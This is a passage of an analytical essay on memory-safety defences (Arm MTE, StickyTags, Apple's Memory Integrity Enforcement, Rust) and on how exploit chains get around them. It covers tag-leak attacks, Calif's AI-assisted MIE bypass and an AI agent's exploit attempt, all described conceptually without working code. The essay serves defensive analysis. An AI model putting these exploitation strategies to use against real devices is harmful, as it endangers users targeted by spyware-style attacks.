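StickyTags, the system Gorter and colleagues built, extends this idea. It sorts blocks by size and assigns tags in a fixed cycle, so a tag repeats only after 15 other blocks. Any overrun that stays within those 15 blocks fails, even if the attacker knows every tag. This protected range is 240 bytes in either direction for the smallest blocks and 3.75 MB for the largest. In tests on eight known flaws of this type, StickyTags fully stopped seven. It also has less overhead than random tagging, because it doesn't have to retag memory at every reuse. VUSec, the group's laboratory in Amsterdam, reports a total overhead of 4%, compared with 20.2% for Scudo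 combined with an existing tool that tags the stack. However, a block keeps its tag after the program frees it, so StickyTags doesn't protect against use-after-free.

The leaks matter most in the later stages of a chain. To use one, an attacker needs to run code on the phone and time the results. JavaScript in a web page can be enough, and so can an ordinary app that attacks the kernel. An attacker who sends a malicious message usually can't do this at first, so they still have to guess the tag in the first stage. Suppose each of three stages needs one correct tag. If the attacker guessed all three, the chain would work on about 1 phone in 4,096. If the attacker guessed only the first and leaked the other two with 95% success each, it would work on about 1 in 18. It would still fail on the rest, mostly by causing a crash.

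Arm did not treat the leaks as a defect. *New TikTag Attack Targets Arm CPU Security Feature* (Kovacs) reports Arm's reply that it doesn't expect tags to be secret from software in the same address space. Arm added that the part of MTE that relies on chance was never meant as a full solution against an attacker who can guess repeatedly or leak tags. In the summary of its advisory on the subject, Arm calls MTE a "debugging aid" for finding memory errors. Its marketing had claimed more. An infographic from Arm (2023) quotes Google as saying that the technology makes memory bugs "very hard (if not impossible)" to exploit.

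Google's Chrome team acknowledged the leak but chose not to fix it, because the sandbox around Chrome's JavaScript engine isn't meant to keep memory contents or tags secret. Chrome also didn't enable its MTE protection by default at the time. The Android team called the leak a hardware flaw in the Pixel 8, decided to address it in Android's own use of MTE, and paid the researchers a reward.

Noh and colleagues, who include researchers at Google and Ampere, cite this kind of leak but still defend MTE as a security feature. They argue that it doesn't need to stop every exploit if it makes most of them unreliable and easy to detect. That seems right for spyware that must work quietly, but it is less reassuring for a stage of an exploit chain where the attacker can first check whether the tags match.

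### From the Pixel 8 to the Pixel 11

The Pixel 8, released in October 2023, was the first production phone that let its owner turn on MTE, according to Brand (2023) of Project Zero. Google left it off by default. Apps don't use it unless their developers enable it (Android Developers, *Arm Memory Tagging Extension (MTE)*). Android 16 added Advanced Protection, an optional high-security mode, but even this mode uses MTE for only a few processes.

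GrapheneOS, an independent security-focused version of Android that has so far run only on Pixels, began using MTE in the same month the Pixel 8 came out. It now applies MTE to the kernel and nearly all of its own system processes. It leaves MTE off by default for most apps that users install, because some are incompatible, but users can turn it on. The project's experience suggests that MTE's drawbacks are tolerable on phones Google has already sold, at least for people who care a lot about security.

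The Pixel 11, which Google began selling on 20 August 2026, seemed to reverse this progress. Nine days later, GrapheneOS announced in *Pixel 11 doesn't yet meet the GrapheneOS security standards* that it couldn't finish its version for the phone because MTE was missing from the software, the firmware and "near certainly hardware". It said Google appeared to have cut the feature to save money, and advised people not to buy the phone.

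Some evidence seemed to support this. Notebookcheck's *Leaked documents show Google planned and then cut a key Pixel 11* reported that a developer found many references to MTE in the Pixel 10's start-up software and none in the Pixel 11's. Leaked documents from Google's chip team also listed MTE support as a top-priority feature, but the entry was crossed out.

By 1 September, GrapheneOS had changed its view of the hardware. In a post quoted in Privacy Guides' *Pixel 11 Has Hardware MTE Support, "May Still Be Usable" for GrapheneOS* (2026), it said the chip had at least minimal support for MTE, but that the firmware had disabled it. GrapheneOS now suspected that Google had removed most of the hardware acceleration for tags from the processor's cache to save money, and that this made MTE too slow to use.

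Later tests weakened that theory. In November, GrapheneOS tried MTE on the Pixel 11 with Android 17 QPR2, a quarterly update that restored firmware support. *GrapheneOS for Pixel 11 is almost here* (Simons, 2026) reports that the project found a performance loss similar to that on other Pixels. According to *Conditions for GrapheneOS support on the Pixel 11* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, GrapheneOS also said that the removal in the leaked documents applied to designs that Google didn't end up using.

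Anoni.net looked for a statement from Google about the phone's lack of MTE and, as of 14 November, had found none. Google's launch announcement and its developer notes for the update didn't mention MTE. The phone may have shipped without it because of unfinished firmware, a late technical problem or a decision about cost, but the public evidence doesn't show which.

Google's December update brought MTE support to Pixel 11 phones. Keverenge reported on 3 December that GrapheneOS had nearly finished its own support for MTE on the phone but had no release date (*Pixel 11 gains the missing security feature that held back GrapheneOS support*, 2026). The update changes less for people who stay with Google's software, because MTE still protects only a small part of Android, and only if they turn on Advanced Protection. Apple, by contrast, keeps a stricter version permanently on in the iPhone 17.

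### Other Android phones and x86 computers

Chips from other companies support MTE too. Google (2023) listed MediaTek's Dimensity 9300 among the early chips with the feature, and Arm said the phone maker Honor was making MTE available to developers. Qualcomm, which supplies chips for many expensive Android phones, added it later. GrapheneOS noted in its August announcement that the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 "finally has MTE".

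Motorola's Signature 27 could become the first Android phone other than a Pixel to use MTE widely. GrapheneOS says the phone meets all its security requirements with Qualcomm's version of MTE. The phone is already on sale. But it still needs firmware and software updates, and GrapheneOS won't be available on it until 2027, according to Sharma (2026) in *GrapheneOS says Motorola jumped the gun with the Signature 27 launch*.

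Samsung has had hardware that supports MTE for years, as the tests on the Galaxy S22 showed. In April 2026, Android Authority's *This useful Pixel memory safety feature could come to Samsung phones* described code suggesting that One UI 9, Samsung's version of Android, would have an MTE switch. The code included a warning that the feature would slightly reduce performance. Such a switch would make MTE available to many more people, but most would probably never change the setting.

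A lack of suitable chips is no longer the main obstacle to MTE on new high-end Android phones. Phone makers have to decide whether to turn it on for everyone and accept slower software and more crashes, including crashes from old bugs that used to go unnoticed. Until they turn it on, an attacker who targets Android phones in general will rarely have to guess a tag.

Most desktop computers and many servers use x86 processors from Intel and AMD, which can't run Arm's extension. In October 2025, the two companies announced ChkTag, a shared plan for memory tagging on x86. It adds processor instructions that check tags to catch overruns and uses of freed memory. Software built for ChkTag is meant to run on older x86 processors too, though without the protection, so developers could adopt it before most users have new machines.

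## Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement and the exploit that survived it

Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) in September 2025 with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. MIE combines type-separating allocators, which older iPhones already had, with a stricter form of memory tagging and several measures to keep the tags secret. It is always on for the kernel and more than 70 other processes. The M5 chip in recent MacBooks also supports it. Apple considers MIE the most significant memory-safety upgrade to any consumer operating system. Less than eight months after MIE's release, Calif, a small security company, had a working exploit against a Mac with MIE switched on.

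### Stricter tagging

Arm published its tagging extension in 2019 as a tool for finding bugs. Apple studied whether it could also stop attackers and decided the original design was too weak. Apple then worked with Arm on a revised specification, the Enhanced Memory Tagging Extension (EMTE), published in 2022.

One weakness of the original extension is that it doesn't check access to untagged memory. This includes global variables, which sit outside the blocks an allocator hands out and often hold important settings. If the administrator field from the earlier example were a global variable, an overrun from the tagged block holding the user's name could reach it unchecked. With EMTE, according to Apple, an attacker must know a tagged region's tag to reach untagged memory from that region. This makes it much harder to get around tagging by targeting untagged memory.

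Apple also ruled out asynchronous checking, because the delay between a bad memory access and its detection gives an attacker time to do damage. MIE always uses the synchronous mode that badly slowed the Pixel 8's fastest core.

To limit overhead, Apple tags only the small blocks that its allocators can't separate from one another. It estimated how many tag checks its operating system would make and designed the iPhone 17's chips to handle that load, devoting some chip area, processor speed and memory to it. Noh and colleagues measured a small average slowdown on the M5, which supports Apple's claim that users won't notice the checks, though their analysis was preliminary and covered only the chip's performance core.

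MIE covers other companies' apps only if their developers turn it on. Apple intends this option particularly for messaging and social apps, through which an attacker can reach a specific person. If a messaging app's developer doesn't turn on MIE, the first stage of an exploit chain through that app may be easier than the later ones.

### Keeping the tags secret

On the Pixel 8, timing leaks let attackers learn tags without causing a crash. Apple says it designed its chips so that a tag's value can't influence speculative execution, which should prevent such leaks. Apple had learned from its first version of pointer authentication, in which timing differences could reveal a valid signature.

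An attacker might also try to predict the tags. Allocators choose them with a pseudo-random generator whose seed determines its output, so Apple reseeds the generator frequently.

Spectre variant 1 was harder to deal with. In this speculative leak, the processor wrongly guesses the outcome of a condition in a program, and code briefly reads data it should not reach, including tags. General fixes slow programs too much for everyday use, so Apple limited how far such a leak can reach, and the attacker has to contend with type separation here too.

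Apple estimates that an attacker would typically need 25 or more vulnerable pieces of code to have more than a 95% chance of success, unless one of them is related to the flaw under attack. If all the pieces had the same independent chance of working, each would work about 11% of the time, and ten would give the attacker about a 70% chance of success. Apple considers such an attack impractical, but AI makes it easy to search a large body of code for a known pattern, so this part of MIE could weaken even if nobody finds a fault in its design.

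A separate component, the Secure Page Table Monitor, guards the memory where the system stores tags and the memory behind the kernel's allocator, even after an attacker has compromised the kernel. The kernel also has to follow an app's tag rules when it reads or writes memory on the app's behalf. Otherwise the app could use the kernel to make an access that the processor would block if the app tried it directly.

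### Apple's tests against spyware chains

Apple's own offensive security researchers worked on MIE from 2020 to 2025, starting with attacks on paper, then moving to simulations and finally to prototype hardware. For the evaluation, they took exploit chains that attackers had used against Apple's systems and tried to make them work against MIE.

Apple published results for six of these chains, with a chart of the steps that the allocators, tagging or both would stop. MIE stopped all six early, when the attacker still controlled very little. An attacker who loses one memory-corruption flaw to a fix can often substitute another, but MIE blocked so many of the other steps that Apple's team couldn't restore any of the chains this way. The few kinds of corruption that remained were too unreliable to build an exploit on.

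Old chains are a fairly easy test because their builders weren't trying to get past MIE. Apple recognised this and also examined newer flaws it thought most likely to survive. The team listed every way to exploit each one, as it had done with SockPuppet, and reached the same conclusion.

Six chains is a small sample. If they were independent draws, the failure of all six would still be consistent with a survival rate of up to 39%, at which six failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time. Apple's evidence is stronger than this suggests, because the team also tried substitute flaws and could explain why those failed. But Apple designed the defence, chose the flaws and judged the results.

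Apple admits that some flaws survive Memory Integrity Enforcement, such as an overflow within a single block of memory. It calls these flaws extremely rare and says that even fewer would lead to a complete exploit. This is probably true of the flaws Apple had seen by 2025. But an attacker needs only one that works, and how many they can find depends on how much code they can search.

MIE may also make chains more expensive to maintain. According to Apple, breaking one step often ruins the whole strategy, and the attacker has to start again with entirely new flaws. In the cost model above, a three-stage chain cost $300,000, or $100,000 a stage. If a fix removes one flaw, replacing it costs the attacker $100,000, but if the fix also makes the other stages useless, each rebuild costs $300,000. This is a gain for the defence, though it depends on how quickly an attacker can build a replacement.

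### Calif's exploit

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a handful of technology companies, including Calif, early access to Mythos Preview, according to TechRadar's *This work is a glimpse of what is coming*. Calif was already exploring how AI could help build exploits that still work under memory tagging. Its researcher Bruce Dang found the flaws on 25 April. Dion Blazakis joined the company two days later, and Josh Maine built the tools. By 1 May, they had a working exploit.

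The exploit starts from an unprivileged user account on macOS 26.4.1 and gains root privileges, which let an attacker administer the whole system. Calif ran it on a real M5 Mac with MIE protecting the kernel, and says it was the first public exploit of its kind on that hardware. It is a data-only attack, so it does not redirect the kernel's control flow in the way Apple introduced pointer authentication to prevent.

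Calif withheld the details until Apple had fixed the flaws. In July, Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* explained that both were in code that connects a Mac to file servers. One is a type confusion, in which a malicious server makes the kernel treat one kind of record as another. The other leaks leftover contents of kernel memory. The exploit combines them in a familiar way, using one flaw to reveal information and the other to corrupt memory.

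These flaws help explain how an exploit can survive MIE. Tagging is designed to catch overruns and stale pointers, but a type confusion can begin with a valid pointer to a record that is still in use and in its proper place. Type separation prevents confusion that comes from reusing memory, but this one arose because the kernel misinterpreted a server's reply. In the leak, the kernel handed over a block it was allowed to read but had never filled. MIE was therefore unlikely to catch the initial errors. It could still obstruct the attacker's next steps, and Calif describes it as a mesh of overlapping filters between the two flaws and root access.

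Calif says that Mythos Preview helped identify the flaws and assisted throughout the exploit's development. The model found the flaws quickly because they belong to known classes. Bypassing a new mitigation was harder for it to do alone, and Calif says human expertise helped there. The exploit is therefore good evidence of what experts can do with a strong model, but it doesn't show that the model could have done the same without them.

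### The fix and the missing report

Calif hand-delivered a printed report to Apple's headquarters in May. Apple fixed both flaws in macOS 26.6 on 27 July, 87 days after Calif had a working exploit. Anyone else who found the same pair could have used it for most of that time.

Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6* (2026) credits the type confusion to Calif "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research", along with four other individuals or teams. Claude is Anthropic's family of models. Apple credits only Dang for the memory leak. It says an app could use the type confusion to crash the system, but doesn't mention root privileges, so a reader deciding how urgently to update would have had little reason to single out that bug.

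Apple had already fixed, in May's macOS 26.5, another kernel flaw that Calif reported, but ironPeak's *Pardon MIE?* (2026) points out that this flaw was not part of the MIE exploit.

Calif originally promised to publish a 55-page report once Apple had shipped a fix. In July it said it would present the full exploit at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and publish the report afterwards. As of mid-November, the list of Apple research on Calif's website (Calif, 2026) didn't include it. The report matters because knowing the classes of the two flaws isn't enough to work out how the exploit got through the rest of MIE. Apple has a larger problem if the exploit used a technique that works with many kinds of flaw than if it depended on an unusual feature of these two.

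### How much work went into the week

The dates suggest that a small team can get past the best mitigation on the market, which Apple spent five years building, within a week. The comparison is unfair to Apple in one respect, because MIE has to obstruct many flaws while Calif needed only two that worked together.

The week also leaves out earlier work, because it is counted from when Calif found the flaws. The company had been reporting vulnerabilities to Apple since March and had reported 38 by late July. Its staff already knew Apple's kernel and exploits under memory tagging well. A team without that knowledge would probably need much longer.

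Three people working for six days would be 18 person-days, though Blazakis wasn't there for all six. That is close to the 22-day median in the older RAND study, so the Calif exploit took roughly as much work as an ordinary exploit used to, even though it faced a much stronger defence.

Calif may also have made many failed attempts. The title of its Black Hat talk, which Suiche (2026) links to in a post about the challenge, refers to "the ashes of 100 vulnerabilities". If this means that Calif worked through about a hundred flaws to get one exploit, the success rate was around 1%, and the six days cover only the successful part of the search. The number may be just rhetorical, but a quick success can still come at the end of a long and expensive search.

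None of this contradicts Apple's published claims that MIE makes exploit chains more expensive, not impossible. Calif agrees that MIE "was never meant to be hacker-proof" and expects AI to find more flaws powerful enough to survive it. The exploit is evidence against treating MIE as a hard barrier to memory corruption in general, though particular rules within it may still be hard barriers to the errors they cover.

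### From a Mac to an iPhone

Calif's exploit was a local attack, so it needed an ordinary account on the Mac or some other way to run a program there. A remote attack on an iPhone would first have to break into an app or browser and then escape its sandbox, and MIE would be an obstacle at several points. An attacker with only Calif's two flaws could not take those first steps.

There were also other ways to get root on the same Macs. Apple's notice for macOS 26.6 lists at least seven other flaws that could give an app root privileges. Apple attributes them to errors in permissions, file paths, timing and input handling, and describes none as memory corruption. MIE isn't designed to stop such errors. Calif says its route wasn't necessarily the easiest way to get root. However, the route did give control over kernel memory, which a program running as root doesn't automatically have.

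The result still matters for iPhones because they share their kernel with Macs and a full exploit chain usually ends with an attack on the kernel. Calif showed that MIE can fail at that last stage. It was an open question in May whether MIE would also fail at earlier stages.

Since then, researchers have demonstrated attacks on iPhones too. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) reports that Calif showed a jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro running iOS 27.0.1 at the Hexacon security conference in Paris in October. A jailbreak removes Apple's restrictions on what the phone can run. This one was untethered, meaning it keeps working after a restart, and WinFuture calls it the first untethered jailbreak on current hardware since iOS 9. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reports that researchers bypassed MIE with an iPhone jailbreak, which Apple then countered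 with an update.

On 3 November, Calif demonstrated an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at unusual risk, such as journalists and politicians. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Blockierungsmodus geknackt*, reports that the attack arrived in a PDF sent through AirDrop, Apple's system for sharing files between devices. This is much closer to a spyware attack than the Mac exploit was, because the attacker didn't start with an account on the device. However, AirDrop normally requires the sender to be nearby, whereas an attack by message can come from another country.

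AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) adds that the jailbreak persists after an update to iOS 27.2. That persistence is valuable to an attacker, but it doesn't show that the original attack would succeed against a phone already running iOS 27.2.

The November attack isn't necessarily a second failure of MIE, because an attacker can also break into a phone through logic bugs, which MIE doesn't address. But the Mac exploit has become hard to dismiss on the grounds that iPhones are different, because by November the same small company had publicly attacked Apple's current phone twice, once while the phone was in its most restrictive mode.

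### How many flaws would be enough

We can't tell from one exploit what share of flaws remain exploitable under MIE. Calif considered its pair especially powerful, though not unique. The ExploitGym tests would be a natural way to measure this share, but they didn't include memory tagging.

The answer matters more as AI finds more flaws. In September, Apple fixed 273 vulnerabilities across its products, which Zero Day Initiative's *The Apple Security Update Review for September 2026* (2026) connects to AI-assisted discovery. Suppose, for illustration, that one flaw in a hundred could support an exploit that survives MIE. Someone who finds six flaws would have a 6% chance of finding at least one that works. With 38 flaws, the number Calif had reported by July, the chance would be 32%, and with 273 it would be 94%. A defence that stops 99% of flaws therefore gives much less protection against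 an attacker who can collect hundreds of them. The 94% figure is too high for Apple's September fixes, because many had nothing to do with memory corruption, but the chance still rises with the number of flaws found.

Defenders search the same code, so attackers who save a flaw for later risk losing it. Four individuals or teams besides Calif reported the type confusion that Calif used. In its July notice, Apple credited about 20 people for reporting one out-of-bounds write in the kernel. An attacker saving either flaw for a chain would have lost it in that update. If Apple is right that losing one part usually ruins the rest of a chain, frequent discoveries by other people could make chains against MIE hard to maintain even when they become quicker to build.

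The skill required also limits the number of attackers. When Calif described the flaws it had exploited in July, it invited people and AI systems to build their own exploits from them. In *Calif MIE, Part I*, Suiche (2026) published an AI agent's own account of one attempt. The agent ran on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and worked for 43 hours over five days. Suiche left the technical choices to the agent, but commented on its progress and told it when it had reached a dead end. The agent gained a limited ability to write to kernel memory, but it didn't get root.

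This was a weaker test of MIE than Calif's exploit because the agent worked mainly in a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. Address randomisation, a much older defence, eventually held the agent up. The leak revealed less in the quiet virtual machine than it would on a busy Mac, so the agent couldn't reliably find the addresses it needed. It described the remaining work as "real but boring", which was optimistic given that it hadn't finished. The attempt suggests that, in August 2026, the right pair of flaws and a capable open model weren't yet enough to repeat what Calif's experts had done with Mythos Preview.

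## Rust in Android, Linux and browsers

Allocators, memory tagging and MIE limit what an attacker can do with the memory errors in software. Rust's designers wanted to stop programmers from writing such errors. Google, Mozilla and the Linux developers now use the language in code that attackers can reach. But Rust protects only the code written in it, and in 2026 AI systems found flaws both in old C code and in Rust's own foundations.

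### Ownership, borrowing and bounds checks

In Rust, every value has one owner at a time, usually a variable or a larger data structure. When the owner goes away, the program frees the value's memory. Other code can borrow the value through a reference, and a part of the compiler called the borrow checker enforces two rules:

- A reference can't outlive the value it points to.
- At any moment, a value can have either one reference that allows changes or any number of references that only allow reading.

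In the closed-tab example, the borrow checker would reject code that closed a tab while another part of the browser still held a reference to it. The second rule stops a program from adding to a list while other code holds a reference into it. If the list outgrew its block of memory, the program would move it to a larger one, and the other code would have a stale pointer to the old block.

The compiler applies these rules before the program runs, so they don't slow it down. They don't rely on secrets or randomness, so an attacker has nothing to guess or leak.

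The length of a user's name usually isn't known when the program is compiled, so Rust checks lengths while the program runs. If the program tries to copy a 17-byte name into 16 bytes, Rust panics, stopping the operation in a controlled way. The attacker may crash the program, but the administrator field doesn't change.

Safe Rust also prevents the two kinds of error behind Calif's Mac exploit, both of which memory tagging tends to miss. Rust code without unsafe sections can't treat one kind of record as another or read memory before giving it a value.

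### Why unsafe code remains

An operating system has to write to hardware addresses and call existing C code, and Rust's borrow checker can't verify either. It also can't handle some useful data structures, such as lists whose items point to each other. Rust therefore lets programmers mark sections of code as unsafe and take responsibility for them. Most of Rust's checks still apply in these sections, but the code can also do a few extra things, such as follow a pointer that the compiler hasn't checked. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe sections, according to *Rust in Android*, a Google progress report (Vander Stoep, 2025).

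Rust programmers usually wrap unsafe code in a function that safe code can call. The function is sound if safe code cannot corrupt memory by calling it, whatever arguments it passes. C has no such rule, so the author of a C library can write in the manual that callers must never pass a null pointer, and anyone who does is at fault. In Rust, if safe code could corrupt memory by passing a bad argument, the library is at fault, even if no real program has ever done so. *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* (Kobzol, 2026) argues that people who compare published vulnerability counts for the two languages often overlook this difference.

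### Android's figures

In November 2025, Vander Stoep reported that memory-safety flaws had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. The industry figure is usually about 70%, and Android was above that in 2019. But that share can also fall when other kinds of flaws become more common, so the number of memory-safety flaws per line of code is a better measure.

Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines, which is about 5,000 times as high. Google more cautiously claims a reduction of "more than 1000x".

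The caution is sensible because a single flaw is a tiny sample. Even if Rust code of this size contained 4.7 discoverable flaws on average, there would be about a 5% chance of finding one or none. That average would equal 0.95 flaws per million lines, about one-thousandth of the rate in C and C++.

The comparison may also favour Rust because people have had less time to search the newer code. The figures predate Mythos Preview and the AI searches of 2026, which could well raise the count. But even if AI found 50 flaws in those 5 million lines, Rust would have 10 per million, a hundredth of the rate for C and C++.

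Unsafe sections also seem less dangerous than one might expect. About 200,000 lines of Android's Rust, or 4%, are unsafe. If these were as error-prone as C, they would contain about 200 flaws. Vander Stoep suggests that they have fewer because most of Rust's checks still apply, programmers can reason about each small section separately, and reviewers examine them closely.

The one flaw was CVE-2025-48530, an out-of-bounds write in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library that decodes images. Google caught it before public release. A phone may decode an image sent by a stranger, so a flaw in a decoder could serve as the first stage of an exploit chain. Google concluded in its post-mortem that guard pages in the Scudo allocator made this flaw impossible to exploit. But Google was still working with phone makers to make Scudo mandatory, so a phone with a different allocator might have been exposed if the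 flaw had shipped.

In the cost model above, Rust reduces the number of flaws an attacker can try. Suppose an attacker can reach 100,000 lines of C at one stage, which would contain about 100 flaws at Google's historical density. If each flaw has a 1% chance of getting past the other defences, the chance that at least one works is 63%. Rewriting 90% of that code in Rust leaves about ten flaws and cuts the chance to 10%. Cheaper AI searches can't find the 90 flaws that were removed, but a more capable AI could raise the odds for the rest. At 5% each, ten flaws would give a 40% chance.

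A thousandfold drop in flaw density from C to Rust doesn't make a phone a thousand times safer. In the example, the total number of flaws falls only about tenfold because nearly all the remaining ones are in the last 10,000 lines of C.

After subtracting deleted lines, Google's engineers added slightly more Rust than C++ to Android in the first three quarters of 2025. This count leaves out code from chip makers and other suppliers, but exploit chains can use flaws in that code too. For example, the final flaw in GitHub's three-stage Android chain was in Qualcomm's kernel code.

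Vander Stoep also reports that Rust changes at Google spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that engineers have to undo medium and large changes about a quarter as often. Other companies are adopting Rust quickly too, partly because AI coding agents make it easier to try a new language. *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (nikomatsakis, 2026) quotes a statement that Meta's engineers wrote twice as much Rust in the first part of 2026 as in the previous nine years combined. Google's low vulnerability density may not carry over to code written with agents, since Google's results come from experienced engineers and careful review.

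### The Linux kernel

Linux first accepted Rust code in 2022, and its maintainers stopped calling Rust support an experiment in December 2025. Nearly all of the kernel is still written in C. Android's first kernel with Rust support is based on Linux 6.12 and includes Google's first production driver in Rust. Google is also working with Arm and the software company Collabora on a Rust driver for graphics chips. An ordinary app can usually send requests to the graphics driver, so a memory flaw there can give an attacker the last stage of an exploit chain.

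The first CVE assigned to Rust code in the Linux kernel was CVE-2025-68260, published in December 2025. The bug was in the Rust version of Binder, which Android apps and services use to communicate. An unsafe block removed an item from a linked list on the assumption that no other thread could be changing the neighbouring items. Code elsewhere in the driver broke that assumption, so two threads could change the list at once and corrupt its pointers.

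The known effect of the flaw in the Rust version of Binder was a crash. Kernel developers published 159 vulnerabilities in C code on the same day, though the kernel contains far more C than Rust. A flaw in Binder is worrying because apps need access to Binder, and attackers have exploited the older C version.

### Chrome and Firefox

Google has replaced Chrome's parsers for PNG images, web fonts and JSON, a common data format, with Rust versions. Parsers are a good place to start because they handle data directly from websites. Chrome's developers follow a "Rule of 2", which allows code to have at most two of three risky properties: untrusted input, an unsafe language and high privileges. A C++ parser therefore has to run in a sandbox, but a Rust parser doesn't.

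Mozilla sponsored Rust's early development and shipped the first Rust component in Firefox in 2016. In 2017 it replaced Firefox's CSS engine with one written in Rust.

The JavaScript engines in both browsers are still written mainly in C++, as is most of the code that displays pages. In November 2026, attackers exploited a use-after-free in Chrome's XML code. Safe Rust would have prevented this error, but nobody had replaced the code in time.

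### Does old code get safer with age?

Google thinks it can reduce memory-safety flaws without rewriting all its old C and C++. It argues that flaws become rarer in code that no longer changes much, because people keep finding and fixing them, while new code introduces more. In 2024, Google estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. If developers write new code in Rust, the total should fall even if they leave the old code alone. Android's experience up to 2025 fits this, because memory-safety flaws fell as a share of its vulnerabilities without a wholesale rewrite.

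If the decline continued at the same rate, 1,000 flaws in new code would shrink as follows.

| Age of the code | Flaws left, slower estimate | Flaws left, faster estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 years | 294 | 135 |
| 10 years | 87 | 18 |
| 27 years | 1.3 | 0.02 |

In 2026, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its careful security reviews. The flaw lets a remote attacker crash a machine. This flaw alone doesn't refute Google's argument, because even under the slower estimate, an occasional old flaw would remain in a large body of code. A crash is of little use in an exploit chain, but Carlini and colleagues report that the model also found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, that gave an attacker on the network full control of a file server.

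More fundamentally, Google's estimate is based on flaws that people found. Suppose a program starts with 100 flaws that human researchers can find and 100 that they almost never notice. After 27 years, nearly all of the first group are gone, while the second group remains. Based on past discoveries, the program would seem almost free of flaws, but a tool that can find the second group could still find 100 flaws despite the code's age.

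We don't know how large that second group is in real software, but the OpenBSD search shows that both defenders and attackers can afford to look for it.

Google's argument still seems right about where to start, because new C code adds flaws of both kinds. It is less convincing as a reason to keep old C code that strangers can send data to. Google has begun to replace some of that code, and its *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using AI to rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust.

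### Flaws in Rust's standard library

Nearly every Rust program uses the standard library, and much of that library relies on unsafe code underneath its safe functions. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, November 2026) reports that Microsoft's FORGE Lab found several memory-safety flaws in the library with Hyenas, an AI-powered scanner. Some of them let a program written entirely in safe Rust trigger undefined behaviour, meaning the language no longer guarantees anything about what the program does. Bae groups the flaws into three patterns of misplaced trust.

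The first pattern is trusting other code not to panic. An unsafe section may leave a data structure half-updated while it calls a function defined elsewhere. If that function panics, Rust's automatic clean-up runs on the half-updated structure and may free the same block of memory twice. This mistake is also common outside the standard library. RustSec's *Advisories with keyword 'memory-safety'*, part of a public database of flaws in Rust packages, lists at least four packages with similar flaws from September 2026.

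The second is assuming that user-supplied code is correct. Rust lets programmers write their own versions of standard operations, such as reading data from a source. In a 2021 case listed by CVELogic, the standard library used the result of a custom read operation in unsafe code without checking it, so a faulty operation could break the library's memory safety.

The third pattern is trusting the underlying system. The standard library passes many requests to the operating system and relies on the replies. An unexpected reply may cause unsafe code to violate the safety guarantees that safe callers depend on. Bae says that bugs at this boundary are now within reach, while the first two patterns are familiar but still hard to avoid.

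A separate project is trying to prove that such flaws are absent. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes an open effort, begun in November 2024, that combines four verification tools. The library has about 34,000 functions and a new release every six weeks, so the project has to keep updating its proofs as the code changes. A finished proof would be much stronger evidence than an AI search that found no flaws, but it would still rest on assumptions about the operating system, and the third pattern shows that such assumptions can be wrong.

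### Holes in the compiler

A soundness hole in the compiler can affect a program that has no unsafe code of its own and uses only correct libraries. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) includes a search for such holes. The researchers asked Claude to prove that safe Rust keeps its guarantees, and looked for errors where the proof failed.

*Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude found several dozen bugs in the compiler. One lets a five-line program in safe Rust read memory after freeing it. The borrow checker fails to detect when one part of an expression frees a value that another part still references. Rust developers traced the error to a test version of the compiler from April 2019. Carlini, a co-author, asked people who know Rust well to check the example before he filed a bug report in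 August. The report was still open on 3 December, and a contributor was working on a fix.

Faisal reports that about 178 similar issues remain open. An October report by jsnell, *struct's lifetime requirements can be bypassed via covariant field assignment*, had described another hole, which turned out to be 11 years old. Rust types can require data to last as long as the program needs it, but in some cases the compiler fails to enforce this.

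The Rust project gave the October report high priority but not the highest. Owen (2026), in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*, quotes the project's reasoning that a bug nobody found for so long "cannot actually be that easy to hit", which resembles Google's argument about old code. This reasoning makes sense for accidents, because programmers had written Rust for 11 years, apparently without running into the problem. It applies less to someone who looks for holes on purpose, particularly with AI.

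### What an outside attacker can reach

Both compiler holes require particular source code, and an attacker who sends a phone an image or a web page can't choose the source code of the program that opens it. Owen reports that exploiting the October hole requires clean-up code written with malicious intent. Anthropic describes its finding as a bug, not a security vulnerability in the traditional sense.

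An attacker who can choose the source code seldom needs a compiler flaw. In August 2026, an attacker made several popular Rust packages, including `arrayref`, depend on a malicious one. The malicious package's build script downloaded malware (*Атака на пакет arrayref Rust*, 2026), which was much simpler than corrupting memory.

Holes in the Rust compiler matter to services that compile strangers' code and assume it is harmless if it has no unsafe sections. They could also help someone plant a flaw in a widely used package. Reviewers look hardest at unsafe sections, so they might miss a use-after-free in code that appears safe, and an outsider could later trigger it with ordinary data. Planting such a flaw would take patience and a position of trust, so it seems an unlikely way to build most exploit chains.

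The FORGE flaws are harder to classify. In the first two patterns, the function that panics or gives a wrong answer is usually the program developers' own code, though an outsider might still make it panic with malformed input. Whether that helps an attacker depends on how the program uses the library, so a flaw in the standard library isn't necessarily a flaw in every Rust program.

Bad data alone can trigger other flaws. RustSec lists two examples from autumn 2026: a database that reads out of bounds when a key is too short, and a package for the zstd compression format that exposes leftover memory when it unpacks a corrupt file. Leaks like these could reveal the addresses an attacker needs to get past address randomisation.

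| Flaw | What the attacker has to control | Possible use in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| The two compiler holes | The program's source code | Very little, unless the target compiles strangers' code or someone plants a flaw |
| FORGE's first two patterns | Usually source code, sometimes input that causes a panic | Depends on the program |
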